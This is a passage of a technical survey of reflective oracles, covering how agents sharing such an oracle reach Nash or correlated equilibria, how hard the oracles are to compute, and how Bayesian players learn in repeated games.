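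These programs refer to each other in a circle. With two agents, E₁ runs A₂, which contains the code of E₂, and E₂ runs A₁, which contains the code of E₁. Quining lets us write such programs. They halt because A₂ submits the code of E₂ to the oracle instead of running it.

Consider the normal-form game in which player i's payoff for the actions (a₁, …, aₙ) is the expected value of uᵢ(F(a₁, …, aₙ)). Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i outputs 1. The main theorem of the 2015 paper is that the mixed strategies (s₁, …, sₙ) form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

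To prove the theorem, take any player i. When Eᵢ runs Wᵢ(a), each other agent makes its own call to the oracle. These calls are independent, so the other agents' actions are independent draws with probabilities sⱼ. The expected utility of Wᵢ(a) is therefore the payoff of action a against the others' mixed strategies. The strategy sᵢ is a best response if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest such payoff. By the result for a single agent, this holds exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2). Applying the argument to every player proves the theorem. The previous section showed that an oracle reflective on all queries exists, and agents that share such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium.

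Conversely, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Suppose a game has rational payoffs, F returns the list of actions, and (s₁, …, sₙ) is any equilibrium. We prescribe that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ, for each i. The stronger form of the existence theorem gives an oracle that keeps these n answers and is reflective on all other queries. The comparison machines query the oracle only about each other, so their behaviour depends only on the prescribed probabilities. These form a Nash equilibrium, so by the theorem the oracle is reflective on the n prescribed queries too.

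The probabilities in an equilibrium may be irrational, and in some three-player games they must be. The definition of a reflective oracle allows this because it restricts only the thresholds to rational numbers. Many oracles can also give the same equilibrium, because an oracle answers many queries unrelated to the game.

The equivalence first appeared in a comment on the research forum where the oracle was developed, according to *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria* (jessicata, 2015), which announced a draft of the paper.

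Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many or infinitely many moves, in which each player receives a reward from 0 to 1 after every move and gives less weight to rewards in the distant future. The value V of an action is now the weighted average reward a player can expect from taking it and then playing optimally. A program with access to the oracle can estimate this value to any desired accuracy by planning far enough ahead, because the total weight of the remaining rewards limits the error. For two actions α and β, Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that outputs α with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and the agent again makes one query at the threshold 1/2.

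The resulting equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that each player would act optimally even after sequences of moves that never occur. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

### Matching Pennies and the Stag Hunt

In Matching Pennies, let the winner get 1 and the loser 0, and let action 1 be heads. The first player plays heads with probability p and the second with probability q. Heads wins for the first player with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q, so its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

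(q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q.

The second player wins with heads when the first plays tails, so the same calculation gives its comparison machine the probability 1 − p. The first player therefore asks the oracle whether the second is more likely to play heads than tails, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The second asks whether the first is more likely to play tails than heads, and chooses by the same rule.

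If q were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make the first player choose heads for certain. Then 1 − p would be 0, so the second player would choose tails for certain and q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were below 1/2, the same steps would make q equal to 1, so q must be 1/2. The second player therefore plays both sides, which is possible with a reflective oracle only if 1 − p = 1/2. Every reflective oracle thus makes both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Together the two players behave like the liar, and their randomness also comes from the oracle, since neither agent flips a coin of its own.

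The Stag Hunt has more than one equilibrium. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and get 1 each. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts the hare gets 3/4 whatever the other does. If the other player hunts the stag with probability q, hunting the stag has expected payoff q, and the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

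(q − 3/4 + 1)/2 = q/2 + 1/8.

This is above 1/2 exactly when q is above 3/4. If either player hunts the stag with probability above 3/4, the other must therefore hunt it for certain, and so must the first. If either player's probability is below 3/4, both must hunt the hare. Otherwise, both hunt the stag with probability exactly 3/4.

| Each player's probability of hunting the stag | P(E = 1) | Oracle's answer to each player | Expected payoff of each player |
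|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 for certain | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1 for certain | 1 |

In the middle row, both players hunt the stag with probability 9/16, and one of them hunts it alone with probability 3/8. On average, they do no better than if both had hunted hares.

By the converse theorem, each of these equilibria occurs with some reflective oracle. The agents' code and the payoffs are the same in all three cases, so the choice of oracle alone determines which equilibrium the agents play. Game theorists call this choice *equilibrium selection*. Both players would be better off with an oracle that answers 1, but if the oracle answers 0, a player who hunted the stag would hunt alone and get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the better action, so every reflective oracle makes the agents defect.

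The definition of a reflective oracle does not exclude unreasonable equilibria either. Suppose that two players get 1 each if both choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. Choosing action 1 can only help. But if each player expects the other to choose action 0, both actions are worth 0, and the oracle's answers may lead both players to choose action 0. Game theorists have proposed many *refinements* of Nash equilibrium, some of which exclude cases like this. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) derives Nash equilibrium from a small set of axioms, and finds that every refinement either violates at least one of them or has no solution for some games.

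### A foundation for game theory?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their theorem as a foundation for game theory "in which players aren't special". The agent's procedure supports this description because it uses only W_A(0) and W_A(1), which can be simulations of a whole world that contains other agents. The agent does not need a list of players or a separate theory of how they think. The theorem includes a list of players only so that the result can be compared with a normal-form game.

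The oracle also gives the agents correct beliefs about each other's behaviour, which rationality alone does not. According to *Rationality and correctness in n-player games* (2022), players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if their rationality and their specific beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The paper also proves that players who form their beliefs by themselves, without a shared starting point, cannot in general all know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct.

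*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) restates a theorem of the economist Robert Aumann. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it fits a model in which everyone is rational, this is common knowledge, and all players start with the same beliefs about how everyone will play. In these beliefs, the players' choices are independent and have the equilibrium probabilities. A reflective oracle meets the conditions that beliefs are shared and choices are independent, because all players draw on the same set of probabilities and separate calls to the oracle are independent.

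Agents that consult different reflective oracles can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, as the Stag Hunt shows. Suppose the first player consults a reflective oracle with which both players would hunt the stag, and the second consults one with which both would hunt hares. Each oracle is correct about machines that use it, but not about the opponent, which uses the other oracle. The first player therefore hunts the stag alone and gets 0. In Matching Pennies, using different oracles would do no harm, because all reflective oracles agree about that game.

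Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical, and find it hard to justify for players in the real world. They suggest it may be more reasonable for partly cooperative groups, such as members of one culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that interacting agents can share a single reflective oracle even if their prior beliefs differ.

The theorem therefore explains how players can be ordinary parts of the world and still predict each other. It does not explain how they come to share one set of predictions, which the older theory of Nash equilibrium also leaves unexplained and simply assumes.

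### Self-ratification

Philosophers had arrived at a similar consistency condition by thinking about a single decision. Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose an act that they will still consider best once they have decided on it. An act that passes this test is *ratifiable*. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, gives a formal definition: an act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative act b,

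E[u(a) | a] ≥ E[u(b) | a].

The condition "| a" means that the agent has updated its beliefs about the world after learning that it performs a. It then checks whether b would have been better under those beliefs.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their oracle to *self-ratification*, a version of this test by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. If the players in Matching Pennies can predict each other accurately, the first player's choice of heads is evidence that the second has predicted heads and will play tails. The first player would then rather have chosen tails, so heads is not self-ratifying. Tails fails in the same way, but flipping a fair coin passes.

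The two approaches impose consistency in different places. A self-ratifying agent updates on its own choice before comparing the alternatives, while a best responder calculates what each action would cause without this update. But the oracle's predictions about the other players already depend on how the best responder actually behaves, because those players consult the oracle about it. Fallenstein and colleagues describe reflectivity as a set of global constraints on all the players' strategies at once.

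Halpern uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that ratifiable acts exist if randomising carries no penalty and the evidence from a random choice is the average of the evidence from the acts it mixes. To show that the second condition matters, Halpern describes an accurate predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it predicts the agent won't take. Taking either box for certain is not ratifiable, but choosing each with probability 1/2 is. In a variant, the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever the agent randomises. An agent that randomises would then rather take the red box for certain, so no act is ratifiable.

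A predictor that relies on a reflective oracle cannot sharply separate certainty from randomness. Suppose it asks the oracle whether the agent takes the red box with probability above 0.99, and puts the money in the blue box if the answer is 1 and in the red box otherwise. A best responder that shares the oracle will take the red box with probability exactly 0.99. At this threshold the oracle may answer the query at random, and it returns 1 with probability 0.5. The money is then equally likely to be in either box, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it must be to randomise. A consistent solution like this always exists because the existence theorem covers every such world program.

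Mixed strategies raise a further problem, which Gibbard discusses in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). A mixed equilibrium strategy can be the only self-ratifying one, but it is only weakly so. A player who expects to use it finds every other mixture of the same actions equally good, and so has no reason to choose that exact mixture. Gibbard suggests that each player might instead choose a single action, as long as the other does not know which. The equilibrium probabilities would then describe only what the players believe about each other.

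In Matching Pennies, a player that consults the same reflective oracle as its opponent cannot always choose heads, because its opponent would predict this and exploit it. The oracle instead randomizes its answers so that each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, the only mixture consistent with both players' predictions. A player cannot shift this mixture in its own favour. If the first player lowers its threshold for playing heads from 1/2 to 0.499, it still plays heads with probability 1/2, but the second player's probability of heads falls to 0.499, because only at that value can the oracle randomize its answer to the first player's query.

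Gibbard also argues that the difficulty comes from a choice being evidence about something it cannot affect, and that it can arise without a rational opponent. He imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. The higher the chance of smoking a person chooses, the more likely he is to have the gene. At some intermediate chance, smoking and abstaining look equally good, and this is the only ratifiable choice. Gibbard's argument agrees with the aim of Fallenstein and colleagues, who wanted one theory to cover players and everything else.

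### Correlated answers

The Nash equilibria of a game can be isolated points, as in the Stag Hunt, where the players hunt the stag with probability 0, 3/4 or 1. The average of two equilibria is usually not an equilibrium. Reflective oracles have the same property, which makes it hard to study how the players' behaviour changes with their programs or payoffs. Jessica Taylor therefore defined a version of the oracle that corresponds to a broader concept from game theory. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, an online post, describes an earlier attempt to define such an oracle.

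*Correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced, is a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Forges and Ray (2024) explain that Aumann later justified the concept without relying on Nash equilibrium, by deriving it from players who maximise their expected utility given their private information. These players start from common beliefs, but their choices need not be independent.

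Taylor's oracle drops independence in the same way. It draws the answers to all queries together from a joint distribution D, rather than making a separate random draw for each call. A query now lists several options, each with a payoff that may depend on the answers to other queries, and the correct answer is the option with the highest expected payoff. D is reflective if every answer that occurs with positive probability is correct after conditioning on the oracle having given it. This conditioning is necessary because an answer can now carry information about what the other players have been told.

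Taylor limits the definition to a finite set of machines that provably halt, and does not let a query depend on its own answer. Otherwise the liar would be a problem again. It is certain to output 0 conditional on the answer 1, and 1 conditional on the answer 0, so neither answer could be correct.

For a game, player i's query lists its actions and the payoff of each, given the answers that the other players receive. The distribution D is then reflective exactly when, for every action a that the oracle recommends to player i with positive probability, and every alternative b,

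E[uᵢ(a, others' actions) | i is told a] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, others' actions) | i is told a].

This is the definition of a correlated equilibrium, so the two concepts match. If the answers are independent, the condition becomes the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Taylor uses this special case to prove that a reflective distribution always exists.

The set of reflective distributions is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reflective distributions is reflective. If both distributions sometimes give the answer a, conditioning their average on a gives a weighted average of their conditional distributions. Since a is the best option under both conditional distributions, it is the best option under their average. If only one distribution ever gives the answer a, conditioning the average on a gives the same result as conditioning that distribution on a, so a is still the best option.

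In the Stag Hunt, let h be the probability that the oracle tells both players to hunt the stag, r the probability that it tells both to hunt hares, and k the probability that it tells only the first player to hunt the stag. Let k also be the probability that it tells only the second. A player who is told to hunt the stag should believe that the other will join in with probability at least 3/4, so h/(h + k) ≥ 3/4. A player who is told to hunt the hare should believe that the other hunts the stag with probability at most 3/4, so k/(k + r) ≤ 3/4. These conditions simplify to

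h ≥ 3k and k ≤ 3r.

The mixed Nash equilibrium has h = 9/16, k = 3/16 and r = 1/16, and satisfies both conditions with equality. But the oracle can also have both players hunt the stag half the time and both hunt hares the other half, for an average payoff of 7/8. No ordinary reflective oracle can do this, because the players' calls would be independent and the players would sometimes choose differently. Equilibrium selection becomes a larger problem, since the oracle now selects from a continuous range of solutions.

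In return, the solution can change smoothly with the game. Let the hare be worth c instead of 3/4. When c is below 0, both players hunt the stag in the only Nash equilibrium, and when c is above 1, both hunt hares. In between, there are three equilibria, in which each player hunts the stag with probability 0, c or 1. As c rises from below 0 to above 1, the probability of hunting the stag must fall from 1 to 0, but it has to jump somewhere because the mixed equilibrium's probability rises with c. A correlated oracle can avoid the jump if, with probability 1 − c, it tells both players to hunt the stag, and otherwise tells both to hunt hares.

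Taylor's follow-up post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves a general form of this result. The map from a game's payoffs to its set of correlated equilibria satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so one can use it in further fixed-point arguments, for example about agents that choose their policies. The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex, so the map from payoffs to that set does not satisfy the conditions.

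*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) shows that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that is continuous, has convex sets of solutions, applies to every game and satisfies three axioms of rational play.

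## How hard a reflective oracle is to compute

The agents in the previous section reach a Nash equilibrium only if something supplies the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved a theorem in the opposite direction, which shows how to compute the answers when only finitely many queries matter. One turns the queries into a game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, and reads the oracle's probabilities off the players' strategies.

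### From queries to a game

The theorem covers a finite list of n queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). The machines may query the oracle only about pairs on the list, and each machine makes at most B calls, whatever answers it receives. Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the ith query. Because the number of calls is limited, one can write each machine's probability of outputting 1 as a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ by going through every sequence of answers it might receive. For example, a machine that makes the ith query twice and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are 1 has the polynomial xᵢ².

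The game has a *main player* for each query, who chooses 0 or 1. The probability that main player i chooses 1 will serve as xᵢ. This player's payoff is pᵢ for choosing 0 and should average P(Mᵢ = 1) for choosing 1. The player then prefers 1 when P(Mᵢ = 1) is above pᵢ and 0 when it is below, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

Payoffs in a game depend on the players' actions, not directly on their probabilities. Representing x² requires two independent random draws with the same probability, but a single player's action provides only one. A machine that queries the oracle about itself causes another difficulty, because the main player's payoff for choosing 1 would have to depend on how often that player chooses 1, which a normal-form game does not allow.

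Each main player therefore has B *copy players*, whose independent choices stand in for the oracle's answers in the main players' payoffs. Each copy has an *auxiliary player* that keeps the copy's probability equal to the main player's. Each query therefore needs 2B + 1 players, and the whole game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each.

The copy and the auxiliary play a variant of Matching Pennies. The copy gets 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary gets 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability x and the copy with probability c. On average, the auxiliary gets x(1 − c) for choosing 1 and (1 − x)c for choosing 0, and the difference between these is

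x(1 − c) − (1 − x)c = x − c.

In every equilibrium, c = x. If c were below x, the auxiliary would choose 1 for certain and the copy would match it, so c would be 1, which is not below x. If c were above x, both would choose 0 for certain, so c would be 0, which is not above x.

### The liar as a three-player game

The liar makes one query, about itself, so n = 1, B = 1 and the game has three players. The liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the threshold is 1/2. The main player gets 1/2 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 1 when the copy chooses 0 and nothing when the copy chooses 1.

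| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Main's payoff | Copy's payoff | Auxiliary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The main player prefers 1 if the copy chooses 1 less than half the time, and prefers 0 if the copy chooses 1 more than half the time. Since the copy chooses 1 with probability x, x must meet the same conditions as the oracle's answer to the liar, and only x = 1/2 does. The copy therefore also chooses each action with probability 1/2, which it will do only if the auxiliary is equally likely to choose either action. So in the game's only equilibrium, all three players choose each action with probability 1/2.

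Swapping the main player's two payoffs for choosing 1 gives the game for the self-confirming machine. This game has equilibria at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, and an algorithm that looks for one equilibrium may return any of them.

Another machine M queries the oracle twice on (M, 1/2) and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². The same reasoning as for the liar gives x² = 1/2, so x must be 1/√2, or about 0.707. This is irrational, so a computer can approximate it with fractions, but no fraction equals it.

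Converting a game into queries and back makes it larger than it needs to be. When two agents play Matching Pennies through an oracle, each comparison machine runs the other agent twice, so n = 2 and B = 2. The resulting game has ten players instead of the original two.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will now find an oracle that is reflective on the list. But these algorithms can be slow. Even writing out the game's full payoff table can be a problem, because ten queries with one call each give 30 players and more than a billion combinations of actions. An algorithm can avoid the full table if each payoff depends on only a few players' actions.

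Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems guaranteed to have a solution because a path with a known beginning must have an end, although the path may be exponentially long. A fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, including computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

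This hardness carries over to reflective oracles. It holds even for games with many players in which each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on at most three others. By the theorem of the previous section, reflective answers about the comparison machines of such players are an equilibrium of their game, so a fast way to find the answers would also find the equilibrium fast. The proofs for the two problems are also similar. Daskalakis and his colleagues also used small games in which an auxiliary player forces one player's probability to equal another's.

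In an approximate equilibrium, no player uses an action whose payoff is more than some small ε below the best available. If x − c were greater than ε, the auxiliary would still have to choose 1, and so would the copy, so each copy stays within ε of its main player. The resulting oracle can give wrong answers only to queries whose threshold is close to the machine's true probability, but its probabilities may be far from those of every exactly reflective oracle. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2007 that, with three or more players, coming close to an exact equilibrium can be much harder than finding strategies that nearly satisfy the conditions for one. Correlated oracles may be easier to compute, since linear programming finds correlated equilibria, and approximate correlated oracles are conjectured to be computable in polynomial time.

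### A search for the full oracle

The theorem about finite lists doesn't cover many useful machines. For instance, the procedure that copies another machine's probability has no upper limit on its number of queries, and those queries can involve infinitely many thresholds. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle for all queries is limit-computable by giving an algorithm that searches for one.

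The algorithm lists all queries as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. At level k, a *partial oracle* assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. To test it, the algorithm runs the machines in these queries for k steps each. If a machine makes one of the first k queries, it receives each answer with the assigned probability minus 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The subtraction allows for rounding. With the remaining probability, or if the machine makes a query further down the list, the run ends without an output.

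The test can therefore underestimate the probability of an output, but never overestimate it. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above the threshold p in this test, the partial oracle must answer 1 for certain. If the machine outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the partial oracle must answer 0 for certain. The algorithm rejects a partial oracle that breaks either rule. It tries to extend a partial oracle that passes to level k + 1 by adding a query and changing the earlier probabilities by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no extension passes the test, the algorithm backtracks.

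Suppose that the liar's query is first on the list and that the liar takes 20 steps to finish. Up to level 19, the liar produces no output in the test, so any probability passes. At level 20, only 1/2 does. If the search began with probability 0 at level 1, the permitted changes up to level 20 add up to

1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2²⁰ = 1/2 − 1/2²⁰,

which is just too little to reach 1/2. The search must go all the way back to level 1 and begin with another value.

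The search can always continue because rounding the probabilities of any reflective oracle at each level gives partial oracles that pass every test. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the algorithm can return to a given level only finitely often, and its choice there eventually stops changing. The limit of these choices is reflective because the tests run for longer and longer with smaller and smaller margins, so any wrong answer would fail at some level. Leike and colleagues present this as a constructive proof. The search is explicit, but the proof that it can always continue relies on the earlier existence theorem, which uses Kakutani's theorem.

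The algorithm is also far from practical. Level 10 already has about 10³⁰ partial oracles, though the search need not visit them all.

### No known error at any stage

Leike and colleagues compare a limit computation to an *anytime algorithm*, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer of unknown accuracy. In this search, the accuracy is unknown only because the search may later abandon the branch that contains the current partial oracle. If it never does, the oracle's probabilities at level k are within 1/2ᵏ of their final values. But a machine that takes a million steps to finish may rule out the whole branch at level one million.

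No algorithm can remove this uncertainty for all queries. If an algorithm could compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to within 1/3, we could use it to build the machine D from the earlier proof about the halting problem. D would compute the oracle's answer about D and do the opposite. Leike and colleagues note that a similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

This argument does not rule out the method for finite lists, because that method has to work out each machine's polynomial first. If D used the method to predict itself, the method would have to run D, which would start the method again. D would then never halt, and the theorem covers only machines that halt.

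Agents that use a limit-computable reflective oracle are also limit-computable. Leike and colleagues show that every computable game of many moves has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in limit-computable strategies, even though each strategy is optimal against the others.

Their proof is for machines with two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues extended it to any finite number, where the completed probabilities of all the outputs must add up to 1. At each level, the algorithm now also computes limits on each output's probability from the partial oracle's answers. The lower limit is the highest threshold with the answer 1, and the upper limit is the lowest threshold with the answer 0. The algorithm rejects the partial oracle if the lower limits add up to more than 1 or the upper limits add up to less than 1. For example, if a machine had three outputs with upper limits of 0.3 each, their probabilities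 could add up to at most 0.9, so the partial oracle would be rejected. As the limits for each output converge, both sums approach 1. The construction also produces a step reflective oracle, which has a single cut-off for each output.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. A reflective oracle can assign any completed probability from 0 to 1 to a machine that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. A distribution that an ordinary program can approximate to any chosen precision is computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distributions are computable with every reflective oracle.

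### Easier than the halting problem

A halting oracle would be enough to compute a reflective oracle to any chosen precision. If a branch of the search cannot lead to a reflective oracle, an ordinary program can detect this by checking all the branch's extensions up to some level. A halting oracle can determine whether the program will ever do so, which means the search could avoid such branches from the start.

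That is more power than the task needs. In *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, Taylor (2024) considered a problem named by Scott Aaronson, which is to guess the output of a program that returns true, returns false or runs forever. The guess must be right if the program returns anything. No algorithm can do this for every program, but a reflective oracle can if it is asked whether the program outputs 1 (for true) with probability above 1/2.

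Taylor proved that no single machine can solve the halting problem for every choice of consistent guesser. An ordinary program can list all the machines that halt whichever consistent guesser they use, by searching for proofs that they halt. If one machine could solve the halting problem with any consistent guesser, a program could translate each machine that uses a halting oracle into one that uses a guesser. It could then list all the machines that halt when they use a halting oracle, which no program can do.

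A commenter on Taylor's post used the *low basis theorem*, a standard result in computability theory, to reach the stronger conclusion that some reflective oracles are *low*, but did not write out a proof. An oracle is low if the halting problem for machines that use it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle cannot decide ordinary halting, because machines with an oracle that can decide it have a harder halting problem. The theorem is that any computable binary tree with an infinite path has a low infinite path. The search by Leike and colleagues supports the commenter's conclusion. It explores a tree with finitely many branches at each point and a finite test for each branch, and any infinite path determines a reflective oracle to any chosen precision.

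### Oracles with a time limit

No reflective oracle for all machines is computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a 2018 forum post, shows that the obvious way of requiring the oracle to be right only about machines that finish quickly does not solve this problem. Suppose the oracle must be right about every machine whose running time is at most polynomial in the number n it receives as input. For any program A, we can build a machine that simulates A for n steps and, if A has not finished, queries the oracle about itself with input 2ⁿ and repeats the answer.

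Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps, so the machine stays within its limit. But each call allows exponentially more time than the last. Starting from n = 2, the inputs are 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. If A finishes, the chain of calls eventually reaches A's output, and the oracle has to report that output at every earlier call. The oracle would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, and so could not be computable.

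The fix is to forbid calls that grant more time than the caller has. With a fixed time limit C, the oracle must answer correctly about machines that finish within C steps and query it only about machines with the same limit. It may answer all other queries in any way. A machine cannot write a query longer than C symbols in C steps, so only finitely many queries matter. The post describes these oracles as explicitly computable.

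The post sketches proofs of two results about their power. The first is that the oracle can solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve with f(n) units of memory, where n is the input length, if the time limit is a constant multiple of f(n). The program may need exponentially many steps, so the proof splits the work across a chain of machines. Each machine carries out a few steps, writes the memory contents into a query about the next machine, and returns the oracle's answer. The last machine outputs the result, which fixes the oracle's answer about that machine. That answer determines the output of the machine before it, and so on back to the first.

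The second result concerns *nondeterministic* computations, which accept an input if any possible sequence of choices leads to acceptance. A machine makes the choices at random, and one query determines whether its probability of accepting is above a tiny threshold. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, another forum post, uses this method to find out whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be true. If it can, a random assignment of values makes it true with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. Otherwise the probability is 0, so a query at the threshold 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ always gives the correct answer. The second result needs only one query, but it adds little power to the first, since trying all the choices one after another takes time but not much memory.

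The 2018 post says its results are "super-preliminary" and took about two hours' work. One commenter found the proof about memory unclear and thought the existence proof was not rigorous, though likely to succeed. Another asked for formal statements of the definitions and theorems. The theorem about finite lists can fill the gap in the existence proof, because if we stop every machine after C steps and count an unfinished run as output 0, the possible queries form a finite list and no machine makes more than C calls.

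The first commenter also wanted an upper limit on what these oracles can do, which neither post provides. The same finite list gives a crude one, because it turns the conditions for a reflective oracle into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose size is at most exponential in C. Known algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory polynomial in its size. Memory exponential in C is therefore enough to solve any problem on which all these oracles lead to the same answer. The sketched result guarantees only that the oracles can solve problems that need memory proportional to C, so their true power could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

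## Agents that learn who they are playing against

The best responders described so far know exactly which programs they face. Most players know less. They start with beliefs about how their opponents might behave and revise them as the game goes on. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) showed in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that such players can still come close to a Nash equilibrium. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each player sees everyone's moves, knows its own payoffs, and maximises its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. A strategy now gives the probabilities of a player's next move after any *history*, the record of all moves so far. Each player begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

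Players learn to predict the course of the game if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Since each player responds optimally to nearly correct predictions, their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior. The first player's prior must give positive probability to the best response to the second player's prior, and vice versa. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

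Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a natural prior that fails. Two players repeatedly play a version of Matching Pennies, and each believes that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability. After every round, each player updates its estimate of that probability, almost always finds one side at least slightly better, and plays that side with certainty. The players switch sides as their estimates change, so neither plays heads with a fixed probability, and each player's prior assigned probability zero to what the other does.

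A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium has the required property, but leaves the agents nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

### Grim triggers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The *grim trigger* strategy g_t cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever. If the opponent defects earlier, g_t defects forever from the next round. So g₀ always defects, and g_∞ defects only after the opponent has done so. The class consists of g_∞ and g_t for every finite t.

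Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class keeps defecting, so the best response is to defect too. A player therefore only has to decide when to defect first, if at all, and the class contains a strategy for each possible choice. This holds for every prior over the class.

The decision itself depends on the prior. Take the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a player who defects alone gets 2 while the other gets −1. Let each round count 3/4 as much as the one before, so that cooperating with each other forever is worth

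1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4.

Suppose a player believes that the opponent uses g₀ with probability h and g_∞ otherwise. The expected payoff is 4(1 − h) − h from playing g_∞ and 2(1 − h) from defecting at once, so the player should cooperate if h is below 2/3. Two players with h = 1/2 cooperate forever, and two with h = 0.9 defect forever. In both cases each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

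The grain of truth can be very small. Suppose both players are almost certain that the other uses g₁₀, and spread a tiny probability over the rest of the class. The best response to g₁₀ is g₉, which defects in the tenth round while g₁₀ still cooperates. Both players therefore use g₉, and each gets 0 in that round instead of the 2 it expected. Because each had given g₉ some probability, both correctly predict from then on that the other will defect.

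Leike and colleagues point out that the example no longer works if the class also includes TitForTat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks the opponent equally likely to use TitForTat and g₁, which cooperates once and then always defects. The player can find out which by cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second. If the opponent also defects in the second round, it is using g₁, and the player should go on defecting. If it cooperates, it is using TitForTat and will retaliate in the third round, but the player can restore cooperation by cooperating from that round on. This plan is worth 3.625 against TitForTat and 1 against g₁, an average of about 2.31. No strategy in the enlarged class averages more than 2.125, because a grim trigger never cooperates again after defecting, and TitForTat would not defect in the second round.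 The best response is therefore outside the enlarged class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Two lines of work suggested that no broad class could do better. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considered players whose beliefs satisfy a diversity condition. In many repeated games, each player then chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result. Wyeth and colleagues summarise it as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies:

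- *Learnability.* Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry.* The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
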